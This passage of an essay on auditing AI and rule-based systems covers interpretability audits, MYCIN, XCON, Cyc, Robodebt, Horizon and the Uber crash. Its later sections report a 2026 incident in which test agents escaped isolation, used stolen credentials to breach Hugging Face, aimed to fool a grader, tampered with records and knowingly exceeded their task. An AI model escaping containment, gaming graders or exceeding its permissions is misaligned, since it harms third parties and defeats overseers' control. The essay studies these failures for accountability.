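The best tools all worked without examining the model's internals. For example, one planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and the investigator rarely discovered it through conversation. When a tool made the model write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

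Looking inside the network helped in some cases. For a model that was secretly hostile to AI regulation, conversation alone succeeded in one run out of 16. A tool that listed the model's active features raised this to eight, because the investigator could see features about regulation and knew what to ask about. Two of the outside tools succeeded in 15. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the tools that looked inside made the investigator slightly worse on average.

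Sheshadri and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the investigator. It often ignored useful tools, and misleading results drew it away from questions that would have worked. Another investigator might therefore do better with the same information. For now, their results weaken the assumption that access to a network's internals automatically improves an audit.

The planted behaviours probably make all these figures too optimistic. Training a model narrowly on one odd behaviour leaves clear traces inside it, whereas a flaw that arises gradually in ordinary training might be more spread out. Across tools, the investigator's success rate ranged from 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest, depending on how the team had planted the behaviour. Nobody knows which type a naturally flawed model would resemble. The scoring was also generous, since the investigator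 could make nine wrong guesses without penalty.

Wrong guesses waste time in a real audit because somebody has to investigate them. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) measured how common they are in audits of smaller models that predict patients' outcomes. A language model that could only submit queries found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, while a fixed audit script found it in all 24 of the flawed models. The language model also reported more than a thousand problems, and 60% of those the researchers could check failed the check. It listed more problems on average for models with no planted flaw (17.3) than for flawed ones (10.0).

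Some of the failed reports described something real but minor, such as a small jump in risk for one kind of patient. They were most common for EBMs, whose curves have many small steps that can look like faults to a tester who can't see the curves. The language model reported 22.5 problems per run for EBMs and 1.5 for simple linear models. An auditor who could see the plotted curves would probably dismiss many of these reports quickly, so readability would save work even though outside testing had found nearly all the planted flaws.

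### What people do with a readable model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing a model's workings helps the people who use it. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online in the United States estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The researchers registered their predictions in advance.

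In the first experiment, the model used either two facts about each apartment (floor area and the number of bathrooms) or eight. Some people saw the model's workings, such as the $350,000 it adds for each bathroom and the $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw only its predictions, and a further group had no model. On ordinary apartments, all versions of the model gave the same predictions after rounding, so any difference between them in people's performance had to come from the presentation.

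Seeing a model's workings helped people guess its predictions only when the workings were short. People who saw the workings of the two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions, while those who saw the workings of the eight-fact model were the worst, behind even the people who saw no workings.

Being able to predict the model didn't lead people to better decisions. On ordinary apartments, they followed the clear two-fact model no more closely than the hidden eight-fact one, although copying either would have made them more accurate.

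To test whether people notice the model's errors, the researchers used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms add $700,000 to the model's estimate, far more than they would be worth in a one-bedroom apartment. People who had seen how the model worked corrected this error less than people who hadn't.

| Experiment | People | What was new | Effect of seeing the workings on correcting the error |
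|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Smaller correction |
| 2 | 750 | Prices typical of the whole country | Smaller correction |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people got a warning about the odd layout | Smaller correction without the warning, no clear difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment. The last two experiments fit this explanation, since the disadvantage disappeared when people had already thought about each apartment or when a message pointed out the strange layout. A bank could do the same by asking loan officers for their own judgement before showing them the score.

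Later work has found less harm but little benefit. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people predicted demand for bicycles with a model that was either readable or hidden. The average error was 108.75 with the readable model and 115.90 with the hidden one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Andrew Bell and colleagues tested whether people could anticipate the output of models for two public-policy problems and name each model's most important input. People understood the black-box models as well as the supposedly interpretable ones.

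The apartment experiments provide little evidence about professional auditors. The volunteers earned between $1 and $2.50, had no training in finding faults, and had to price one apartment after another. An auditor can spend days on a model and deliberately look for its errors. The experiments also covered only one simple model in one field, and people might respond differently to a list of rules than to a list of weights.

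The researchers, who were looking for a weakness in the model, were in a position much closer to an auditor's. The visible weights had distracted the volunteers, but they let the researchers see that the model put a very high value on bathrooms whatever the rest of the apartment was like. The researchers therefore knew, before the model had priced any unusual apartments, that it would misprice a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. They point out that this would have been harder to work out with a black box.

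## Hand-built systems in long use: performance, upkeep and readability

The apartment model used at most eight facts, so the volunteers could see all of it on one screen. Hand-written systems kept for years grew much larger. MYCIN, a medical program, had around 500 rules. XCON, which a computer manufacturer used to check orders, reached about 10,000, and Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense, has tens of millions of statements. Engineers could nearly always explain a single decision. They found it much harder to predict the effect of changing a rule and, sometimes, to pay for the system's growth.

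### MYCIN's explanations

Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to identify the bacteria behind serious infections and recommend antibiotics. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print one of its rules, which comes to this:

```
IF    the organism is gram-negative
AND   its shape is coccus (round)
THEN  conclude Neisseria, with certainty 0.8
```

"Gram-negative" describes how bacteria react to a standard dye. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number the experts chose to express how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. The lender's rules ran forwards from the facts, but MYCIN worked backwards from a question, such as the identity of an organism. It looked for rules that could answer the question and prompted the doctor for any facts those rules needed.

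In one session, MYCIN's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The doctor could type WHY before answering, and MYCIN would display the rule it was trying. The display showed that MYCIN had already established that the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. The remaining condition was that the patient had not caught the infection in hospital. If that was also true, the rule concluded that the organism probably belonged to the family Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY displayed the rule that needed the family to identify the organism. The doctor could also type HOW to see the grounds for any established fact. The oxygen finding came from rule 27, and the gram-negative finding came from the doctor's answer to question 11.

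MYCIN could explain its reasoning because it stored every goal it had pursued, the rules it had tried, and why any rule had failed. It could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion, which is often what a patient or an auditor wants to know. These explanations showed the rules that had actually run, so they avoided the usual weakness of post hoc explanations, which may not reflect how a system reached its answer.

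MYCIN also gave good advice. Victor Yu and colleagues tested it on ten cases of meningitis in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979). Eight outside specialists graded the treatments without knowing which came from MYCIN. They rated 65% of MYCIN's treatments acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five infectious disease specialists on Stanford's faculty. Ten cases are too few to show that MYCIN was better than the best of the five, but its advice was clearly comparable to theirs.

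MYCIN never entered routine use, however. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the final chapter of the team's book on MYCIN, the team planned to test it on hospital wards but never did, and retired the infectious disease rules in 1978. The obstacles were largely practical. A consultation could take half an hour of typing, and the program had no connection to the hospital's records, so doctors had to enter everything by hand.

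### What the rules left out

MYCIN had a rule against recommending tetracycline for young children. The drug stains developing teeth, but the rule did not include that reason. A doctor who asked why MYCIN had rejected tetracycline could see the rule, but couldn't learn from the program whether an exception would be reasonable for a child with a life-threatening infection and no good alternative.

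This gap became obvious when William Clancey tried to use the rules to teach medical students. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that the rules were condensed versions of disease models that the program didn't contain, and that people who hadn't written the rules had trouble modifying them. Clancey had once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but in 1993 he thought the label should have described them as a representation of what three particular doctors knew.

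Rules also don't usually state where they stop applying, a weakness that Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, noted in systems like MYCIN. The computer scientist John McCarthy gave the example of a patient with cholera, for whom MYCIN would have recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The tetracycline would presumably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would have died long before then. Nobody could have found this fault by looking for a wrong rule, because MYCIN had no rules about replacing lost fluids.

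MYCIN's designers wanted people to be able to understand and change each rule independently of the others. The certainty factors show why this worked only partly. When two rules supported the same conclusion with factors $x$ and $y$, MYCIN combined them as

$$x + y(1-x)$$

MYCIN ignored conclusions whose certainty factor didn't exceed 0.2. Two rules that each gave 0.1 to *Streptococcus* combined to give $0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.19$, so MYCIN dropped it from the list of possible organisms. If an expert had added another rule with a factor of 0.1, the total would have risen to 0.271, and MYCIN might have recommended a different drug. An expert reading the new rule alone would have seen only weak evidence for *Streptococcus*. Some rule writers therefore chose their factors with the 0.2 threshold in mind, so the number in a rule depended partly on something outside that rule.

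The team could manage such effects with 500 rules and the original authors nearby. *Major Lessons from This Work* says that large rule collections have to be built gradually, and recommends separating definitions, causes and rules of thumb, which MYCIN stored in the same form. MYCIN was short-lived, so it provides little evidence of how much work it would have taken to keep the rules up to date for a decade.

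### XCON's growth

Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose computer parts from hundreds of options, so most of its orders were one of a kind. Technical editors had to find missing or incompatible parts and plan where everything would go. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote XCON, first called R1, a program that took over this work. It filled gaps in an order and drew diagrams showing how the parts, typically about 90, fitted together.

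The prototype had 250 rules and could handle simple orders. McDermott recalls in *The Formative Years* that he guessed it contained about half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had about 750 rules, so the special cases had taken twice as many rules as the basic task. In late 1979, six experts checked its work on 50 real orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten of the mistakes concerned details that human editors didn't work out at all.

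Digital began using the program in January 1980, and the number of rules kept growing. The last column of this table gives the number of pairs of rules, which grows much faster than the number of rules.

| Date | Rules | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | 31,125 |
| September 1979 | 750 | 280,875 |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | 3,123,750 |
| 1987 | 6,200 | 19,216,900 |
| September 1988 | 10,129 | 51,293,256 |

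The trend is clear enough, although the counts come from different accounts and the last jump may partly reflect a change of programming language. In *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported that about half of the 6,200 rules changed every year, or about 12 every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but its engineers found it harder and harder to change, and Digital was developing a new rule language, RIME, to rewrite it in.

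Digital also found it hard to staff the work. In *R1 And Beyond*, an insider's account, Polit calls upkeep probably the largest cost of such a system. The first maintenance group was mostly engineers with no background in AI, and it needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over. The company later set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Eventually no one person could master all the product knowledge, so the engineers divided the rules into modules and each specialised in part of the system.

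XCON was still worth the money to Digital. By 1986, it had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95% to 98% and was saving about $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. University of Auckland's *Configuring the Computer System* puts the savings at about $40 million a year and the development cost at many millions. Both sources are course notes that report other people's figures, and the $40 million figure is Digital's own estimate. Even half the reported savings would have paid for a big maintenance team.

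Some of the yearly rewriting of XCON's rules was needed because Digital kept changing its products, and any program that configured them would have needed the new information. Nobody maintained a trained network on the same orders for comparison. The better evidence against large rule bases is that XCON became harder to change as it grew.

### One rule among ten thousand

The Auckland notes translate into English one XCON rule, which has 14 conditions and decides whether a certain disk drive can go in the top space of a cabinet. Anyone with the parts catalogue could work out what each condition means, but several control the order in which other rules run. One condition requires that no disk space remain unused in another type of cabinet, so that the program fills those cabinets first. Another keeps the rule from running until the program has placed every disk of a different kind.

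Suppose an engineer changes one of those other rules to leave one space empty in the first type of cabinet for ventilation. The change is sensible and easy to read. But the 14-condition rule now never runs on orders with such a cabinet, because a space is always unused, and XCON may fail to place a disk. Both rules look correct, and the engineer had no reason to open the one that stopped working.

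Rules can also override each other. If two rules matched and one used all the facts the other used plus some more, R1 preferred the more specific rule. Here is what could happen if the lender adopted the same policy and added two exceptions:

```
Rule 2   IF ratio is above 0.40 and there is no decision
         THEN refuse
Rule 4   IF ratio is above 0.40, there is a guarantor
         and there is no decision
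         THEN approve
Rule 5   IF ratio is above 0.40, the applicant is under 21
         and there is no decision
         THEN refer to a manager
```

Rule 4 overrides rule 2 for an applicant with a guarantor, although nobody has changed rule 2. For a 20-year-old with a guarantor, rules 4 and 5 both match and neither is more specific. If the program breaks ties in favour of the newest fact, the decision depends on whether the clerk entered the age or the guarantor last. Each rule is readable, but someone would have to read both together and know the tie-break to notice the problem.

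With $n$ rules, the number of pairs that might conflict is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

because each rule can pair with $n-1$ others and this counts every pair twice. For XCON in 1988,

$$\frac{10{,}129 \times 10{,}128}{2} = 51{,}293{,}256$$

At one minute per pair and 2,000 working hours a year, checking every pair would take one person about 427 years. Checking for problems that involve three rules would take far longer, since there are about 173 billion possible trios. Cherniak worried about this kind of branching in a program for a mind, which he imagined would be far larger than this one.

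Nearly all of those pairs are harmless, since a rule about cables, for example, rarely affects a rule about memory boards. XCON's rules belonged to separate subtasks. If the 10,129 rules were divided into 100 equal groups that didn't affect each other, only about 508,000 pairs would remain, or around four years of checking. But all the groups worked on the same partly finished configuration, so a rule in one could still change the conditions for a rule in another, as in the cabinet example. The full count of pairs is therefore an upper limit on the work. The engineers' main difficulty was that they couldn't tell in advance which small fraction of the pairs mattered.

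The annual changes added to the work. A system of 6,200 rules has about 19.2 million pairs of rules. If half the rules change, only about 4.8 million pairs ($3{,}100 \times 3{,}099 / 2$) are left with both rules unchanged. The other three-quarters contain at least one changed rule, so most of what an engineer had learned about how rules fit together could be out of date within a year.

### Rule bases designed for upkeep

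Some of this trouble came from how people wrote the rules. In *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, Yen, Juang and MacGregor blame rules whose purpose nobody has specified. Kingston (2007) describes a habit of putting experts' knowledge straight into a working prototype and then delivering it as the final system, which was nearly impossible to check or maintain as a result.

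AT&T tried a different design for PROSE, a program that configured telephone equipment. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, report that some of its products changed almost as fast as Digital's. Their engineers mostly described the products instead of writing steps for configuring them. For example, one type of shelf has seven slots, which monitoring units share with signal units. The engineers wrote this as a limit on the number of signal units:

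$$\text{signal units} \le 7 - \text{monitoring units}$$

The statement is true regardless of what the program has done so far, unlike the conditions in XCON's disk rule. When a new statement contradicted an old one, the software often detected the conflict before anyone used the system. Product experts without programming experience could read the descriptions with a little help and correct them.

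The designers had to restrict the language to achieve this. It had no general way to express "or" or "not", partly because those would have made the automatic checks too slow. Barceló and Monet's team found the same kind of difficulty in their complexity results. The restriction caused no major problems for telephone equipment. Wright and colleagues were assessing their own system, though, and they didn't report how many hours of maintenance it saved.

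Another design limits how far a correction can spread. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) reviews a method designed for maintaining medium and large rule bases. When an expert finds a wrong conclusion, they attach an exception to the rule that produced it, and the system saves the case that prompted the correction. If the lender attached rule 4 to rule 2, the program would consider rule 4 only after rule 2 had matched, so rule 4 couldn't affect anyone with a ratio of 0.40 or less. In the early 1990s, a pathologist in a Sydney hospital used the method to add around 2,000 rules to a system for interpreting laboratory results, without a programmer's help. The drawback is that an expert may have to enter the same exception in several places.

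These systems show that XCON's difficulties weren't inevitable. A company can keep the effects of a change predictable if it accepts a narrower language or a fixed place for each correction. However, neither design was used for anything as broad as ordinary conversation.

### Forty years of Cyc

In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down the common knowledge that textbooks leave out, such as that people stay dead after they die. He expected that a program with enough of this knowledge would be able to read and learn the rest. Lenat led the project until he died in August 2023, and the company he founded, Cycorp, continued to sell systems based on it. Yuxi Liu's essay *Cyc* (2025) estimates that the project took about 2,000 person-years and $200 million to produce about 30 million statements.

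One of Lenat's favourite examples shows how Cyc reaches an answer. A user searches a collection of photographs for someone smiling, and one caption describes a man watching his daughter take her first step. The words don't match, but Cyc can connect them:

1. The man is the girl's parent, and parents normally love their children.
2. A child's first step is a milestone.
3. People are normally happy when someone they love reaches a milestone.
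4. Happy people normally smile.

A user can read this chain and dispute any step in it. Cyc also records who entered a statement and when, so an auditor can trace the answer back to particular people. No other system in this section offers such complete provenance for a single answer.

Lenat and Gary Marcus's central argument in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023) was that even a long chain of reasoning can be trustworthy if every step and its source are open to inspection, whereas a language model produces text that is plausible but not necessarily correct. They admitted that a logic expressive enough for everything people say in English is normally far too slow to use. Cyc's developers addressed this by adding more than a thousand specialised reasoning programs, each fast at one type of problem. Lenat and Marcus concluded that trustworthy AI would have to combine Cyc's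 approach with language models.

Their case is strongest for single answers. It's much harder to predict how a new statement will affect Cyc as a whole. Most of its knowledge holds only "normally", so an added exception can cancel conclusions that Cyc used to reach. Lenat's team also gave up on making all the statements consistent and instead divided them into contexts, so that vampires can exist in one and not in another. This keeps a contradiction from spreading, but somebody has to choose the right context for each question. Searches also have time limits, so even a true new rule can make Cyc miss an answer it used to find by giving it more paths to try.

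Liu judged the project a failure because, after four decades, Cyc still couldn't learn on its own as Lenat had hoped. By Liu's totals, each statement cost about $7, which many companies would pay for a reliable fact. The larger problem was that Cyc always needed more statements. Cycorp also published few results that outsiders could compare with those of other systems, so both Lenat's optimism and Liu's verdict rest on limited measurement. But in proposing to add language models, Lenat and Marcus themselves conceded that hand-written knowledge wouldn't be enough by itself.

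### Simulated pilots

TacAir-Soar, a more successful large system built on the cognitive architecture Soar, flew simulated military aircraft in training exercises. It had more than 5,200 rules when Randolph Jones, John Laird and colleagues described it in *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (1999). In a 48-hour exercise in 1997, it flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft, on more than 700 missions. Its automated pilots followed orders, coordinated with each other and with people, and accepted new instructions during flight.

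An instructor could also ask a simulated pilot to explain a decision after a mission. A companion program called Debrief reconstructed the situation, changed details and checked which changes would have led to a different choice. An auditor can test the lender's network in the same way. Debrief could also refer to the goals and actions in the rules, so its answers used terms that pilots knew.

The rules had more structure than XCON's. There were about 450 operators (Soar's term for candidate actions), with roughly 12 rules for each. If every rule affected only its own operator, engineers would have to consider about 27,000 pairs of rules instead of 13.5 million. But aircraft affect one another, so a change that looks safe for one pilot can produce a strange result when four fly in formation. The team had to run missions to find such problems.

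Extending the system was manageable partly because air forces already write down much of how their pilots should fly and train them to follow it. The developers could interview pilots and turn established tactics into rules, as the bank did with its lending policy. They didn't use Soar's ability to learn new rules. TacAir-Soar shows that a hand-built system can handle a complicated job with thousands of rules if the people who do the job can already explain most of it.

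Paul Rosenbloom, who created Soar with Laird and Allen Newell, preferred working on architectures to building such systems. He was looking for a small set of fixed mechanisms that could produce a wide range of thought. In his career retrospective, *In Search of Insight* (Rosenbloom, 2025), he describes a complete system as an architecture plus variations, such as the rules for a particular task. He admits that focusing on the architecture probably made him miss insights that come only from building and studying applications.

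By the late 1990s he saw no further way to make Soar simpler and more general, and he left architecture research for about a decade. He later returned to build another architecture, Sigma, and helped develop the Common Model of Cognition, which sets out the account of humanlike minds that several architectures share. He considers insights like these the main product of his work, and says controlled experiments played only a small part in judging it.

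Soar's fixed architecture is small enough to explain in a manual, but auditors can't predict from the manual what 5,200 rules will do over Nevada. Rosenbloom adds that none of the workshops and papers on how to evaluate whole architectures rigorously has truly succeeded. Anyone who has to approve a system built on such an architecture must therefore test that particular system, with the rules it will use.

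## Failure investigations: what could be traced, and to whom

Tests before approval miss some faults, which people discover only after a system has done harm. Investigators then have to find the cause and establish who is accountable. If readable code makes accountability easier, they should reach clearer answers more quickly for written systems than for trained networks. Five failures since 2000 allow a rough comparison.

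### Robodebt's one-line error

Robodebt, the Australian debt scheme mentioned earlier, compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with the income in their tax records. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for the year. If the recipient didn't supply payslips, the scheme spread the total evenly:

$$\text{assumed fortnightly income} = \frac{\text{income for the year}}{26}$$

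Suppose someone has no income for 13 fortnights of a year and claims a benefit of $500 in each. She then finds a job and earns $2,000 in each of the other 13, or $26,000 in all. The formula averages this to $1,000 a fortnight over the whole year. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100, she appears to have been entitled to only $50 in each fortnight she claimed. The agency therefore demands $13 \times 450 = \$5{,}850$, although she owes nothing.

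The commission's expert on social security pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the formula suited only people with stable earnings. It was especially bad for students, because the academic and tax years don't coincide. The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

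Officials didn't need an investigation to find this fault, because government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging would require a change in the law. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that members of an appeals tribunal later rejected averaging in case after case. The government didn't appeal against these decisions, and the tribunal didn't publish them, so each new applicant had to start again. The scheme ended only when the government conceded a challenge in the Federal Court.

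The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined why the lawyers, the tribunal, the ombudsman and the information commissioner had not stopped the scheme. It could compel people to give evidence, and according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), it gathered more than 958,000 documents and held 303 hours of hearings with 115 witnesses. The scheme's formula was short enough to check in a few minutes, but the commission needed the documents to find out who had known the scheme was unlawful and what they had done about it.

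In a sealed chapter, the commission recommended referring individuals for civil or criminal prosecution. In 2024, Australia's public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times in all. Investigators could learn what the scheme did from its readable formula, but they needed emails, briefings and testimony to eventually connect the harm to particular people.

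### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu built for the British Post Office, was also written software, but it was far too large for a branch manager to check. The Post Office introduced it in about 2000 and made the self-employed subpostmasters who ran most branches repay any money that Horizon showed as missing. It also prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon evidence.

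In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled on a claim by 555 people, led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates. He found that bugs had created false shortfalls. In an appendix to the judgment, he assessed each of 29 alleged bugs. One, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, could put a branch's terminals out of sync, so that one transfer was counted twice.

The experts in the case relied mostly on Fujitsu's support records rather than the code. Engineers had kept a log of known errors and written a ticket for each branch complaint they investigated. Many of these records dated from the years of the prosecutions. The Post Office, which had told subpostmasters for years that Horizon was reliable, at first resisted handing over the error log. In 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss a bug that affected about 60 branches, and their notes listed possible damage to ongoing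 court cases as a risk of telling people about it.

Fujitsu's staff could also alter a branch's records remotely. In the older version of Horizon, some of these changes looked as though someone in the branch had made them. A misleading record of who made a change is worse than no record, because a court that sees a subpostmaster's user name beside a transaction will naturally hold the subpostmaster responsible.

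English law made it harder for defendants to challenge such evidence. Until 1999, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement, partly because it was a burden to prove this for every routine record. Courts went back to an older presumption that a machine works unless there is evidence that it doesn't. A subpostmaster therefore had to produce evidence of a fault, but the error log and the detailed transaction data belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office. In 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon.

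The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption in January 2025. It wanted to avoid a full technical inquiry whenever a prosecutor produces a text message or a breathalyser reading, so it proposed to concentrate on software-generated evidence. Trained networks make any new rule hard to word. The network that misread a payslip in the lender's hybrid system was "working properly" in the sense that every multiplication was correct, but a defendant would need to know how often it misreads payslips like hers.

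Individual responsibility remained unsettled even after the judgment. Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of the public inquiry's report in July 2025, when some of the faults were 25 years old. It covered the harm to the victims and their compensation. He found that senior Post Office staff knew, or should have known, that the early version of Horizon could produce false figures, but he deferred a fuller account of blame to a later volume.

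### Six seconds in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The car used a hybrid system in which perception software turned readings from radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into labelled objects, and other software predicted their paths and planned the car's movements. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) could reconstruct the crash in detail because the car had recorded the data passed between these stages.

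| Seconds before impact | What the car recorded |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | An object ahead, labelled "vehicle" |
| 5.2 | "Other", not moving |
| 4.2 | "Vehicle", not moving |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Label switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | "Bicycle", not moving |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | "Bicycle", fully in the car's lane; a one-second delay begins |
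| 0.2 | Delay ends; the car begins to slow and sounds an alarm |
| 0.02 | The safety driver takes the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but whenever the software changed her label, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers more than five metres in four seconds, so an unbroken record would have shown that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms. At about 43 miles an hour, the car travelled another 19 metres in that second. The software also made no allowance for people crossing the road outside marked crossings.

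All three were design decisions that the NTSB could attribute to Uber. Its report doesn't explain why the perception software classified Herzberg as a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle at another. Investigators didn't need that explanation, because any perception system sometimes reclassifies an object, and the rest of the car should have been able to handle that. Uber changed the software to keep an object's history and removed the delay. It then ran the revised software in a simulation of the crash and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

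The NTSB published its findings after 20 months. It named the safety driver's failure to watch the road while looking at her phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. The second-by-second record made Uber's part in the crash unusually clear, but prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver, the only person convicted, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

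### Tracing a break-in to its source

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, involved trained networks acting with far more freedom. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, running them as agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Agents escaped through a shared service that supplied software packages, then used passwords and access keys they found on the internet to get into Hugging Face's systems.

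Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16 without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alarm on July 19 led its staff to investigate activity on their own systems. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its records contained the address of an OpenAI server. The companies identified the source four days after the disclosure using ordinary security records, without having to interpret any model weights.

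Staff could have acted earlier but, as in Robodebt, the organisation continued after a warning. A monitoring tool had raised an alarm on June 27, and responders traced the activity to the same type of test but advised that it didn't need to stop. On July 5, after an outage, they found that agents had taken control of the package service. They rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents hadn't understood the significance of the messages agents were leaving for one another.

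### Reading what the agents wrote

Modern language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This reasoning gave investigators a kind of evidence that was not available in any earlier case. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices, where they examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' improvised message board. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

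The investigators tested how complete their transcripts were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in the transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but most of the transcripts had small gaps, so they contained only slightly more than 90% of that activity. OpenAI couldn't supply the time of each action, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones.

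About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, by exploiting a particular weakness, but many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags. They then wrote that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the calculated flags. Without the written reasoning, an investigator might never have guessed that the agents' motive was to fool a grader.

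The investigators examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. In their transcripts, 97 showed interest in the grader or its code, and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Understanding the grader seemed to be the main motive for about 60 agents, and finding solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two accounts overlap because many agents wrote about both aims, but their difference in emphasis shows that even explicit reasoning doesn't settle motive. Outside readers can't easily judge between the accounts because OpenAI's report contains almost no word-for-word model reasoning, an omission that *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes.

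The evidence about what the agents knew is stronger. As they worked, many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The Robodebt commission, by contrast, had to reconstruct what officials knew from their correspondence and their answers under questioning, sometimes years after the events.

Reasoning of this kind still isn't a direct record of what caused an action. Circuit tracing had already shown Claude 3.5 Haiku writing out a calculation that it had worked backwards from a target answer. The agents had also tampered with some of the other records, so in about 7% of the transcripts the command or its result wasn't the real one. The examples the investigators found were all small tests and easy to recognise, but successful tampering would be harder to find. The investigators found no sign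 that the agents had tried to disguise their reasoning, and don't know why.

### Too much for people to read

There was also too much evidence for people to read in full. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. If the average was five million, a person reading 330 tokens a minute would need about 164 working years to read all 1,300. The investigators therefore used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise the evidence, at a cost of roughly $400,000.

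The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and it tended to write summaries from the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent-looking description, and the summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues checked samples by hand and found no deliberate lies, but doubted they would have noticed every one. An investigator can read written reasoning one page at a time, much like XCON's rules, but may still be unable to read enough of it.

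OpenAI also controlled much of the inquiry. It set the dates and agreed to seven questions, which didn't include how the behaviour had arisen in training. It could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators couldn't run the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. OpenAI did invite them back twice and give them a much fuller set of transcripts, which led them to revise their account. A commenter on LessWrong's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called for investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR itself wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers conduct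 or review the most serious investigations.

### Looking for the cause in training

OpenAI had access to the training records and used other models to search them. One training task told an agent to make a social media post show a particular time, but the website had no way to set it. The agent gave itself full control of its machine and changed the time there. The training program rewarded it for completing the task, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also increased.

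The impossible tasks played a part too. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Per task, the unsolved ones came up about 47 times as often as the others:

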